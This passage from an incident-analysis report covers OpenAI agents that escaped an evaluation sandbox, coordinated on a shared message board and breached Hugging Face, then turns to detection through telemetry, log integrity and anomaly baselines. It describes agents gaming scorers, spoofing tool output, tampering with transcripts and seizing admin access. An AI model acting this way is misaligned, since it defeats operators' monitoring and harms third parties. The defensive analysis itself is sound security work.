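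The credentials alone would only have suggested a link, since more than one thief can obtain the same secret. The hostname and the account are much harder to explain as coincidence. Willison singles out how OpenAI learned it was responsible. It asked another company to cancel credentials and heard that an attacker had already used them. On the same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an AI attacker with no known owner. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

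OpenAI had the agents' complete records but did not know that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had a hostname that led to OpenAI, but OpenAI's report does not say whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognized it before the call. Nine days had passed since agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and almost eight weeks since the observation in late May.

### How many agents took part

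OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym after the restart. According to METR, roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The 1,200 figure is the firmer of the two. OpenAI searched the agents' transcripts for the board's address and found 1,196 that contained it, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Deciding which agents joined the attack takes more interpretation, and METR notes that some may have done so only briefly. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

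METR found that agents recognized the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended and were trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. About 7% of the transcripts contain tool output that the agents had faked, though METR found only small tests of this technique. Attempts to deceive people, rather than the automated scorer, were rare, so there is little sign that the agents were working against their operator's staff, even though they were breaking its rules.

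The investigation was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and relied on the company for data. OpenAI supplied what they requested, including about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought. Nearly all of this material dated from July 7 or later, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before the July 6 rebuild. The late-May observation and the July 19 alert both fell outside the period OpenAI had set. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

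The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and expect that others remain. They noticed no specific case of the model lying, but say they could not rule out that it had misled them.

In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Those limits matter less for the size of the message board, which METR could check against two sources of data, than for why OpenAI did not act sooner. No outsider has published an explanation for the delay.

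### Three kinds of failure

Some signals never reached OpenAI's staff. On July 13, agents took administrator control of Artifactory for a second time, and OpenAI reports no alert about the server until six days later. The agents did little to hide their activity. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had kept these transcripts, but it had focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding work and gave less attention to research runs like these. The company says its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

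People noticed other signals, but no one put them together. One team had seen the message board and the internet access in late May. The responders on June 27 knew about the board and the port sweep, and those on July 5 found a captured server. All of this happened within six weeks and involved the same piece of software, but the leaders who oversaw the July repairs did not know about the board. OpenAI says that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognizing it can take several specialist teams. This is plausible, because a researcher might see agents leaving each other notes as a curious result of training, while a security responder would look for the vulnerability and patch it. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that even after the break-in, it at first understood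 the incident primarily as a security issue and only later as misalignment.

Staff investigated the port sweep, attributed it correctly and judged it tolerable. (The late-May observation may be a similar case, but too little is known about what that team thought.) The alert was probably easy to explain away once responders knew that the sweep came from ExploitGym, because that evaluation asks agents to attack software and should therefore trigger sensors that look for attacks. Analysts close alerts every day because the activity has an innocent explanation, for instance when a suspicious scan comes from testers the company hired to probe its defenses.

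Hired testers, though, normally agree in advance on what they may attack, and the ExploitGym agents had similar limits. Each had an assigned target and instructions to use only one specified vulnerability. The task did not include exploring OpenAI's research network. The responders knew that the evaluation had caused the sweep, but they also needed to ask whether the task called for it.

It is easy to judge the advice to carry on too harshly now that we know which alert came before the break-in. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts its security evaluations had set off without harm. If there were dozens, the advice looks much more reasonable. OpenAI says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

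IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the response. That emphasis fits June 27 and the July 7 restart well but July 8 to July 18 poorly, because OpenAI's responders had no alert to act on during that period.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI paused several evaluations after July 5, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. An earlier stop would have helped only if someone had used the pause to find out what the agents were doing on the message board, and had kept the model away from shared servers until then.

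## Telemetry: what to record about an agent, and where

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's security responders worked from a port sweep and an outage, while transcripts in the company's storage contained the agents' discussions of the message board. A security team needs records of an agent's reasoning and of the effects of its actions, and a way to match the two. It also needs to know which records the agent could have changed.

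Many organizations don't record their agents' reasoning. AWS (2026) reports that customers lack logs of prompts and replies, histories of model versions, and traces of agents' decisions. Nobody can collect this evidence after an incident if the systems never saved it.

Official baselines don't yet require logs of prompts or reasoning either. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) sets minimum logging requirements for most US federal agencies. Their logs must show which identity performed an operation, which network addresses it involved, which objects someone accessed, modified or destroyed, and what changed in privileges and infrastructure. These requirements cover the effects of an agent's actions fairly well, but none of them mentions prompts or reasoning, and the memorandum discusses AI only as a tool for attackers and defenders.

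### The model's input, output and reasoning

The model's input and output text is the best evidence of why an agent acted. It includes any hostile instructions the agent has read. But some vendors give customers only a summary of the chain of thought.

The text a model writes can't establish what happened outside the conversation. The model may write that it has deleted a file when the command failed, or act for reasons it never writes down.

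The vendor can save the text, and so can a gateway that the operator places between the scaffolding and the vendor. An agent normally has no access to either copy, but it writes much of the content, so it could in principle include misleading reasoning. METR found that the July agents worked hard to disguise their actions from an automated scorer but did not seem to bother disguising their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it.

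When a conversation grows too long for the model, the scaffolding may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. A log that stores only the current conversation then loses the original text. OpenAI found that its models sometimes abused compaction while trying to hide evidence of cheating. The log should therefore preserve what the model received at every step.

### Tool calls and results

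The scaffolding's log is usually the easiest record to read, because one line corresponds to one decision by the agent.

A single tool call can set off activity that the log doesn't record. If an agent writes a script and then calls a tool to run it, the log may contain only the script's name and its output, even if the script opened a hundred files or started a background process that kept running after the call ended.

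Whether the agent can alter this log depends on where the scaffolding runs. A coding assistant on a developer's laptop often runs under the developer's account and saves its history as ordinary files, which the agent may be able to edit. If the scaffolding runs on a separate server, the agent would have to break into that server to alter the log. It may still be able to influence the results recorded in the log, since they come from an environment where it can run code.

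### Processes and files on the host

A sensor in the operating system can follow what a script does after a tool call starts it. Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. On Linux, an administrator can use eBPF to attach small programs to these points in the kernel and record each request. The sensor doesn't depend on the agent or its scaffolding, so it also works for an agent that an employee installed without telling anyone.

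The same method can capture some of the model's text. If the sensor also attaches to the machine's encryption software, it can read prompts just before encryption and replies just after decryption. A single sensor outside the agent's code then records both the text and the actions that followed. But this breaks easily if the agent uses an encryption library that the sensor doesn't recognize.

Host records rarely show why an action was taken. They can show that a shell read a file, but on a developer's laptop the developer may open the same file several times a day. They also don't capture most of what an agent does if all its tools are remote services.

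An agent with ordinary permissions can't normally interfere with a kernel sensor, but one with root access may be able to stop it. OpenAI reports that on July 9, two agents separately gained root access to the virtual machine around their sandbox. They could have tampered with a sensor inside that virtual machine. A sensor on the physical machine underneath would have been safer, but it would have recorded less detail about what happened inside the virtual machine.

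### Network flows

Network records cover every program on a machine, including those the host sensor doesn't recognize. A router or gateway can keep the records on a machine the agent doesn't control.

The source address may be misleading, though. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, so their outbound traffic came from a package server, which is expected to fetch things from the internet. To trace a request to an agent, an investigator would also have needed Artifactory's log of which client made it.

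NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. The gateway can attribute traffic to a run if each run has to identify itself, and it can inspect the contents if it decrypts connections. Decrypting connections would not have revealed everything in July, because one agent encrypted a private archive before uploading it. An agent can't easily edit the gateway's log, but it may find a route around the gateway.

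### Identity and control-plane logs

The control plane is the part of a cloud service that creates, changes and deletes resources and permissions. Its log records which credential requested an operation and whether the service allowed it. Such records led to OpenAI's July 19 alert. Agents later used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which direct incoming internet traffic to servers. A control-plane log can also record that kind of change.

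These logs show which credential was used, but not who used it. They also cover reads less completely than changes. For example, a provider may record the deletion of a storage volume by default, but record every file read only if the operator turns on that logging and pays for it.

The provider writes the log, so an agent can't edit an entry as the service creates it. But an agent with administrator rights might turn logging off or delete the stored copies. Turning logging off normally creates its own event, which is useful if another account has already received that event.

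### Changes in the systems acted upon

Databases, code repositories and ticketing systems keep histories of what changed. These histories are the best measure of damage, since a tool call to update customer records may affect two rows or two million. They contain little about data that an agent only read, and nothing about why it made a change.

They are also the easiest records for an agent to alter, because changing the system may be part of its job. METR faced this problem with the message board in Artifactory. OpenAI copied the board's contents on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the machines it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. Regular copies to storage outside the system would have shown whether they had.

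### Joining the records

To join records from different systems, an analyst needs a field that the records share. An account name works only if each agent has its own account. At OpenAI, for example, use of the shared Artifactory credential did not identify a particular agent.

This is one reason to give each agent a unique identity, as NIST recommends. AWS recommends that every such non-human identity also have a human owner who understands its technical role and business purpose, which gives analysts someone to call.

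An agent's identity can stay the same for months while it works on thousands of tasks, often several at once. To separate these tasks, the scaffolding can generate a run identifier, a string unique to each run, and attach it to every model call and tool call. The scaffolding should do this instead of the model, which might omit the string or copy one from another run.

The identifier also has to reach systems that the scaffolding doesn't control. In a method called context propagation, the caller puts the identifier in a request header and the receiving system copies it into its own log. An outside service may ignore the header, in which case the operator can issue a short-lived token for each run. The service has to log the token anyway, and the operator can look up which run received it.

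The operating system doesn't record which agent run a process belongs to. If every run has its own container, the container's name can link operating system events to the run. Otherwise, the scaffolding can record which process it started for each tool call, and the host sensor can track that process and its descendants.

Finally, the systems have to agree on the time. Vought requires federal agencies to keep accurate timestamps and to synchronize their clocks with a traceable source. Missing timestamps created extra work for METR's investigation, whose transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. They tested their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

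A hypothetical case shows what joining logs adds. A company asks an agent to fix a failing test in its billing software. The agent works on a machine called build-12, and three logs contain the following records.

| Time | Log | Record | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Host sensor on build-12 | A process reads the reporting service's settings file | Tests often read settings files |
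| 14:02:31 | Cloud identity log | The reporting service's account exports a customer table | The service exports this table every day |
| 14:03:10 | Network gateway | build-12 sends 40 megabytes to a code-hosting site | Developers upload code there all day |

An analyst would probably close an alert on any one of these events. With a run identifier, the analyst can see that the processes that read the settings file and made the upload both belonged to the billing run. The settings file contained the reporting service's token. The export request came from build-12, although the reporting service runs on a different machine. The exported table was about 40 megabytes.

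Within 63 seconds, an agent assigned to fix a test found another service's credential, someone used that credential from the agent's machine to export customer data, and the agent sent a similar amount of data outside the company. This is ample reason to stop the upload and read the transcript, but it doesn't prove theft, because the upload's contents may not have been visible to the gateway and a user may have asked for the data halfway through the run.

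The join can easily fail. If forty agents share build-12 and one account, the analyst has dozens of candidate file reads and no good way to choose between them. If the cloud provider's clock is 30 seconds slow, the export appears to happen at 14:02:01, six seconds before the agent read the token, so the analyst might reasonably conclude that the file had nothing to do with the export.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

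Joining records is much easier if every tool uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. Linked spans can trace a request from the user's instruction to a database query.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool. It has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for a conversation identifier that can serve much the same purpose as a run identifier. Separate fields record which model the software requested and which model responded, which could reveal that a vendor had substituted one model for another.

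Most of these fields are conditional. A span for invoking an agent must include the operation type and the provider, but it needs the agent and conversation identifiers only when they apply or are available. Chat history, system instructions and model output are opt-in. A company can therefore follow the conventions fully and record durations and token counts but none of the agent's text, which may be enough to find out why an agent is slow but not to investigate what it did.

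The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and that version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. In May 2026 both sets of conventions still had the status "Development". According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, they have since moved to their own repository, which TrueFoundry describes as also still in development. TrueFoundry adds that the MCP conventions cover context propagation, so they may eventually help pass an identifier from agent to tool.

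An unstable standard can break a SOC's detection rules. OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing software not to change which version of the standard it emits by default, so two products in the same company may use different names for the same field. A rule that searches for "gen_ai.system" would miss records that use the newer name, without producing an error.

The conventions also do not make a record trustworthy. Spans often come from software running in the same process as the agent's scaffolding, and an agent that can modify that software can probably modify the spans. Host and network records are harder for the agent to influence, so they remain necessary even if the conventions mature.

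### Log integrity

The most direct protection is to move records quickly to storage that the agent can't reach. Write-once storage accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions until a set period has passed. The program that collects the records should use a separate account, and the agent's environment should have no credentials for managing that account. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine can then stop or falsify future records, but can't erase those already sent.

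Sending records off the machine quickly matters because they can be lost or altered while they are still on it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure for agents where possible. This limits what one run can leave behind for the next, but local logs disappear with the machine. METR's transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and METR attributes part of the gap to containers that had reset and lost their recent history. Some agents had tried to trigger resets to erase their history, though METR saw no sign that they succeeded. Numbering records consecutively would at least make a gap visible.

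A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a record's contents, makes changes to the record visible. If each hash also includes the one before it, altering an old record changes every later hash. This helps only if the hashes are kept where the agent can't overwrite them. Vought's scale of logging maturity requires regular hashing at the "Advanced" level, while the lowest passing level requires only that agencies store their logs.

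According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the CISA reference architecture that accompanies the memorandum divides data into what analysts must be able to search immediately, what they can retrieve later, and what needs immutable storage as evidence. CISA also warns against using the SIEM as the only lasting copy, because the SIEM may discard details when it converts a log. It wants agencies to treat the logging system as a critical target, since an attacker who compromises it can "blind detection" and "corrupt evidence".

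None of this helps if a record was false when it arrived. The remedy is to compare the agent's account of its actions with logs it didn't produce. Software can check every command in the transcript for a matching process on the host, then check every process and outbound connection for a tool call that explains it. If the transcript contains a test run but the sensor recorded a different program, someone should investigate. Some mismatches will be innocent, such as when a test starts several helper programs.

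### Attempts to alter transcripts in July

The July agents tried to change stored logs and to produce false ones. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier counts with looser criteria came to about 50%. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks as intended.

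Some agents edited or deleted logs inside their own containers. METR and Redwood report that the transcripts did not come from these logs, and that agents realized this but tried anyway. The investigators saw no successful edit of the real transcripts after the fact, but they couldn't rule one out, particularly since agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after July 13, when the period under review ended.

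Faking new entries worked better. Agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while the system ran another, which is how the faked tool output got into the transcripts. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused returned "SPOOFTEST" immediately. The agent had to set this up with steps that did appear in the transcript, and it could not receive any output that the transcript didn't also contain. METR's search is known to have missed some cases, so the true share of affected transcripts is probably higher than 7%.

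OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI itself supplied the transcripts that contained the false outputs. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it may mean only that no agent changed a stored record, or its monitors may read a different copy.

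If OpenAI means the narrower claim, both statements can be true, because the storage accurately preserved a false result. Write-once storage would have preserved it too. A host sensor outside the agent's control would have had a better chance of exposing the switch, because it could have recorded the command that actually ran.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was setting up a common monitoring baseline for its research environments, covering identity and access, network activity and the control plane. It was also deploying more sensors on host machines to detect unusual workloads and attempts to gain higher privileges. Together with OpenAI's plans to record and review reasoning more widely, these measures would cover most of the layers that a joined record needs. The published plan doesn't mention a shared run identifier or write-once storage, so it is unclear how easily responders could connect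 the layers or how well the records would survive another takeover.

### Storage, privacy and exposed secrets

Keeping every log is expensive. A 2021 US government policy required agencies to retain vast quantities of logs, which proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most of them. Vought's memorandum replaced that policy, and agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year.

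An agent's text takes up little space if the operator stores each message once, with a list of the messages that each request to the model contained. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and each adds 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one, about four characters of English). The finished conversation is 500,000 tokens long, or about 2 megabytes. But the scaffolding normally sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step, so saving each request in full would take 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) tokens, which is about 250 million tokens or 1 gigabyte. Storing each message once, with the lists, preserves the same information in close to 2 megabytes.

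Reading the text can cost far more than storing it. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 worth of API credits.

Privacy is a harder problem because the most useful records are also the most sensitive. Prompts may contain customer files, medical details or an employee's private remarks, and a sensor that monitors an agent on someone's laptop also monitors that person. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal data, which is one reason not to record them by default. A reasonable compromise is to let analysts search identifiers, times and tool names freely, but encrypt the text and decrypt it only for a specific investigation. Vought's highest maturity level similarly requires that people get access to logs only when they need it.

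Transcripts can also contain secrets. When an agent reads a file that contains a password, the password becomes part of the conversation and can then reach the vendor, the log store and any model monitor. Anyone who can read those copies, including another agent, can use the password. On July 19, agents in one OpenAI evaluation regained administrator access using signing keys that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read.

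The operator can reduce this risk by replacing each secret with a keyed hash before storing the record. In the billing example, the analyst could still see that the token in the settings file was the one used to export the customer table, but couldn't use it. Software that searches for secrets will miss some, and the operator can't delete those from write-once storage until the retention period ends, so it has to revoke the exposed credentials instead.

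## Rules, behavioral baselines and tripwires

The oldest kinds of detector work on fields such as account names, times and counts, without interpreting the agent's writing. They need so little computation that they can run on every record. The data doesn't include the agent's explanations, so an agent can't avoid an alert by claiming that an action was harmless, even when the claim is true.

### Rules

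A rule describes a condition in advance and raises an alert whenever a record meets it. A company that tests AI agents could use this one:

> If a workload labeled as an evaluation calls the cloud provider's identity-management API, alert the on-call responder.

A rule that alerts when an agent creates accounts or changes permissions should fire rarely, because an agent solving a test problem has almost no reason to do either. The analyst who receives an alert can see immediately why it fired. The rule would catch an agent that gave itself administrator rights, and also one that tried and failed, provided the cloud provider logs refused requests. It doesn't depend on the agent's motive, so it works equally well against a scheming model, a careless one and one following a prompt injection.

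In practice the rule needs an exception, because many cloud workloads call an identity service when they start, to collect temporary credentials. The exception keeps every evaluation from raising an alert, but it also means that an agent misusing the permitted call goes unnoticed.

OpenAI's July 19 alert on unusual identity-related calls resembled this rule, but the calls came from the roles of Artifactory, a server that the evaluations relied on. A rule limited to workloads labeled as evaluations would have missed them, because the agents were using that server's identity. The rule therefore has to cover every service the agents can reach.

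The rule would also have missed the takeover in June, because Artifactory keeps its own accounts, separate from the cloud provider's. According to OpenAI's published timeline, agents obtained an administrator token at 20:15 UTC on June 26 and created two administrator accounts in the next 22 minutes. Responders found the compromise on July 5. A second rule, alerting on any new administrator account in Artifactory, could have fired nine days earlier if Artifactory's own log had reached the monitoring system. That rule is easy to write in hindsight, and neither rule would have caught the message board.

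Rules can also match a sequence of events. In the billing example, a rule could raise an alert when a run reads a file that contains a credential and uploads more than 10 megabytes within the next ten minutes. Exabeam's *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise* argues that the risk from agents emerges over a sequence of actions rather than from a single event. Exabeam sells software that looks for such sequences. The argument holds for the billing case but not for PocketOS, where one API call did the damage. A sequence rule also catches only the sequences its author anticipated, so this one would miss an upload eleven minutes after the read.

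Many rules depend on a threshold that someone has to choose, like those ten minutes or 10 megabytes. OpenAI is adding "volumetric detection" to its approved network connections, which means alerts based on how much data crosses them. An agent that builds software packages normally transfers much more data than one that corrects spelling, so a single limit will be too low for the first or too high for the second.

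### Learning what is normal

A behavioral baseline replaces the chosen number with an estimate from past records. An engineer first picks features, which are numbers that summarize a run, such as how many tools the agent called, how many files it opened, what share of its commands failed and how many outside addresses it contacted. The detector then scores each new run by comparing it with runs from the training window, the period used to define normal, such as the past 30 days. The operator decides how high a score must be to raise an alert.

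Detection results depend largely on the features, as the security company Splunk notes in a preview of its training sessions. Sharad explains in *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep* that raw timestamps and usernames become useful only once an engineer turns them into signals such as frequency, rarity and sequence. For agents, Sharad suggests features that capture unusual tool use, access to unexpected resources and departures from the agent's established role.

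Splunk claims more broadly that security teams already have the methods they need. Sharad calls agents "a new entity type, not a new paradigm" and says the main difficulty is getting the right telemetry. Splunk's evidence is a training exercise in which its own product catches a simulated attack. The exercise shows that the product can catch this kind of attack, but gives little indication of how many harmless runs it would flag in a working company.

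### The isolation forest

The isolation forest is a widely used method for scoring a run. It measures how easily random cuts through the data separate that run from the others, on the principle that unusual runs are few and lie apart from the rest. Most other baselines describe normal behavior and measure how far a new run lies from it.

*RIFT* (2026) describes the procedure. The software draws a random sample of past runs, often 256 of them. It picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum in the sample, then splits the sample at that value. It repeats this on each part until every run is alone, the remaining runs are identical, or the number of splits reaches a limit. These splits form a tree, and the software builds many trees from different samples. To score a run, it counts the splits the run passes through in each tree and averages the counts.

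Suppose the only feature is the number of outside addresses a run contacted. In a sample of 256 runs, 255 contacted between 0 and 20 addresses, and one contacted 200. The first split falls at a random point between 0 and 200, so it has a 90% chance of landing between 20 and 200 and isolating the unusual run. A run that contacted 10 addresses has neighbors on both sides, so isolating it takes many more splits.

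The number of splits also depends on the sample size, so the score has to correct for it. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), which applies the method to operating data from a particle accelerator, gives the standard formula:

s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n))

E[h] is the average number of splits needed to isolate the run, and c(n) is the average expected for a sample of n. The second quantity comes from the mathematics of search trees, which have the same branching structure:

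c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For n = 256, H(255) is about 6.12, so c(256) is about 12.24 − 1.99, or 10.25.

A run that takes 4 splits on average scores 2^(−4/10.25), or about 0.76, and one that takes 10 scores 2^(−10/10.25), or about 0.51. A run that takes exactly the expected number scores 0.5. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) explains that a case is more likely to be an anomaly the closer its score is to 1, while a score well below 0.5 indicates an ordinary case. A score of 0.76 means the run was easy to separate from the others, but it isn't a probability, and the operator still has to choose the threshold.

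The method is fast, since scoring time grows only in proportion to the number of runs, and it needs no examples of misbehavior. But it works poorly when only one of a run's many features is unusual. If the detector in the example used ten features and the run looked ordinary on the other nine, a split would pick the unusual feature only one time in ten. The chance of isolating the run on that feature would fall to about 9% per split, and nearly half the trees would go through eight splits without doing so. Adding features to catch more misbehavior can therefore make such a run harder to detect.

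### From employee logs to agent traces

Some evidence from outside the industry's marketing supports Splunk's claim that familiar methods carry over to agents. Bipin Rimal tested whether detectors trained on employees' activity would work on agents. The study converted employee logs and agent traces into a common set of behavioral features and ran thirteen experiments across five domains, using an isolation forest and two neural-network methods.

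The isolation forest was trained on 329,000 user-days of employee activity, roughly what 900 people would produce in a year. On agent traces it kept 97% of its detection power. On benchmarks of agents calling tools through MCP, the transferred detectors retained 104.8%, slightly outperforming detectors trained on that kind of data. They may have learned something general about unusual behavior from the employee data, or the agent data may simply have been a poor training set.

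These percentages are ratios, so they do not measure how good the detectors were to begin with. The usual measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. If a detector scored 0.70 on employees, 97% retention would leave it with about 0.68 on agents, which is not very useful.

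The detectors in Rimal's study could recognize tool misuse, a category from a list of agent risks published by the security organization OWASP. Their AUC for it was between 0.81 and 0.94 on 500 trajectories from ATBench, a benchmark of agent behavior. An earlier test gave an AUC of about 0.52, barely better than chance, but it used synthetic profiles, which are invented descriptions of what each kind of misbehavior would look like in the data. The low score was an artifact of what those profiles assumed about tool misuse, and Rimal calls the method circular.

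The correction makes baselines look better, but it also weakens any other result based only on synthetic profiles. The 500 trajectories are much better evidence, though they come from a benchmark, where harmful runs may differ from harmless ones more clearly than they would among a company's own agents.

Training data from employees has the same problem. Much research on insider threats uses CERT, a synthetic dataset of office activity. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticizes CERT for being static, predating the language-model era, and lacking scenarios that require an analyst to correlate evidence from different systems. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) reports that detectors trained on such datasets often fail in live networks. It describes Chimera, a system in which language-model agents play both honest and malicious employees to produce more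 varied logs. Chimera may well produce better data, but its logs would still reflect a model's assumptions about how malicious employees behave.

### Where baselines fail

A baseline depends on some stability in behavior, but an agent's ordinary work can vary widely. An agent may fix a spelling mistake in one file on Monday and rename a function in 3,000 files on Tuesday. A detector trained on all of this work will accept almost anything, while one trained only on small repairs will flag the large rename. Sharad warns that judging agents by human standards risks many false positives, but that treating them as ordinary automation risks missing anomalies. Separate baselines for each kind of task can help if the task labels are reliable and there are enough runs of each kind to learn from.

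A model update can make a baseline obsolete. The new model may call twice as many tools for the same task, which makes every run look suspicious. If the operator retrains the detector on the new model's first weeks of activity, any misbehavior in those weeks becomes part of the baseline. The operator could instead run the new model on a fixed set of tasks, review those runs and build the first baseline from them. This works only to the extent that the model behaves the same way afterwards.

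Slow change is harder to notice. Suppose a detector compares each week's count of out-of-scope requests with the average of the previous four weeks and raises an alert if the count is 50% higher. If the count grows by 5% a week, it is always about 13% above the recent average, so the detector never raises an alert. After half a year, the agents are making 3.6 times as many such requests as at the start. Also comparing each week with a fixed period that someone has reviewed would catch this, although it would also flag legitimate changes since then.

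OpenAI's data show a real trend of this kind. During one of the training runs behind its research model, agents probed infrastructure outside their task at an increasing rate. A detector retrained every few days might have learned to treat the higher rate as normal. Unauthorized communication between agents became more severe while its overall rate stayed fairly constant, so a detector that only counted messages would have missed the change. Detecting it would have required a measure of each message's severity, which is difficult to compute without understanding the message.

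Misbehavior can also be too common to look anomalous. An isolation forest finds cases that are rare and unlike the rest. If 4% of all runs used a forbidden message board, a sample of 256 runs would contain about ten of them. Those ten would resemble one another, so the forest would need more splits to isolate each one, and more still if more agents used the board.

Some harmful actions are statistically ordinary even when they are rare. The PocketOS agent made one valid API call, so a feature that counted API calls would have shown nothing unusual. Hostile text stored in an agent's memory is harder to detect. According to Chu, it may cause no detectable anomaly either when it enters the memory or when it takes effect.

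### Sommer and Paxson's objection

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described several of these problems in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), long before anyone deployed AI agents. They asked why security teams so rarely used anomaly detection on real networks, even though researchers had studied it for years and machine learning was succeeding in other fields.

They answered that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns mostly from ordinary activity and has to treat anything unlike it as suspicious. That works in a closed world, where the training data cover all legitimate activity, but people keep finding new and harmless uses for a network.

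Sommer and Paxson added that errors are unusually harmful in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do far more damage. Network traffic also varies so much that normal traffic is hard to define. Even a true anomaly is only something unusual, and an analyst still needs to know whether it is harmful, a problem they called the semantic gap. They also argued that researchers lacked realistic data for testing detectors. They concluded that machine learning can be useful for security, but that a detector should have a narrow task and its designers should understand exactly what it responds to.

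Sixteen years later, *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives a similar list for insider threats. Normal behavior shifts, detectors trained on one company's users rarely transfer to another, and both rules and learned models produce far more false positives than analysts can review. The finding on transfer seems to conflict with Rimal's 97%. The two may be compatible, because AUC measures only how well a detector ranks cases, and a detector could rank unusual cases well in a new setting but still need a different threshold there.

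Agents allow some solutions that Sommer and Paxson did not have. An operator can restrict an agent more tightly than an employee, for example by giving an invoice-processing agent five tools and a fixed procedure. *TraceAegis* (2025) takes advantage of this. It records the order, inputs and outputs of an agent's tool calls and compares each new run with patterns learned from earlier ones. It collects these records at a network gateway, so it works even when the operator can't see the agent's prompts or reasoning.

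*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports that TraceAegis achieved an F1 score above 0.94. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of abnormal runs caught, and its maximum is 1. The paper adds that TraceAegis needs labeled templates for every scenario. People can write these templates for invoice processing, but probably not for a general coding assistant, because nobody can list all its tasks in advance.

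Data are also easier to obtain for agents than for staff, because a company can run an agent thousands of times, instruct some copies to misbehave and label the results. But a detector can do well on generated data and fail on real work. *Content-Aware Attack Detection* cites an earlier detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless activity. At that rate, the operator would still have to review most of what its agents did.

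The semantic gap has narrowed the most. *Rising From the Ashes* proposes AI agents that read a user's activity, build baselines for each user and role, and explain why an event is suspicious. Hugging Face's detection in July gives this idea some support, since a language model helped sort the telemetry that revealed the intrusion. A baseline could use little compute to find unusual runs, which a model would then interpret. But a harmful run that the baseline scored as ordinary would never reach the model.

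Sommer and Paxson's objection therefore still applies to a general-purpose agent with broad access, but it is much weaker for a service with a narrow job, such as a package store.

### Detection across a fleet

All the detectors described so far look at one run or one account at a time. An operator with many agents can also compare runs, which may reveal a pattern that no single run contains.

The simplest comparison is to count how many runs do the same unusual thing. Suppose a company starts 10,000 runs a day, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of contacting a certain obscure website for innocent reasons. About ten will do so on a typical day, usually give or take a few. If 60 do so in one day, chance is a poor explanation, even though none of the 60 would look suspicious alone.

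Similar behavior across runs can be innocent even when it isn't due to chance. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but copies of the same model tend to react to the same obstacle in the same way. If a software package breaks, hundreds of agents may search for a replacement on the same site without any contact between them.

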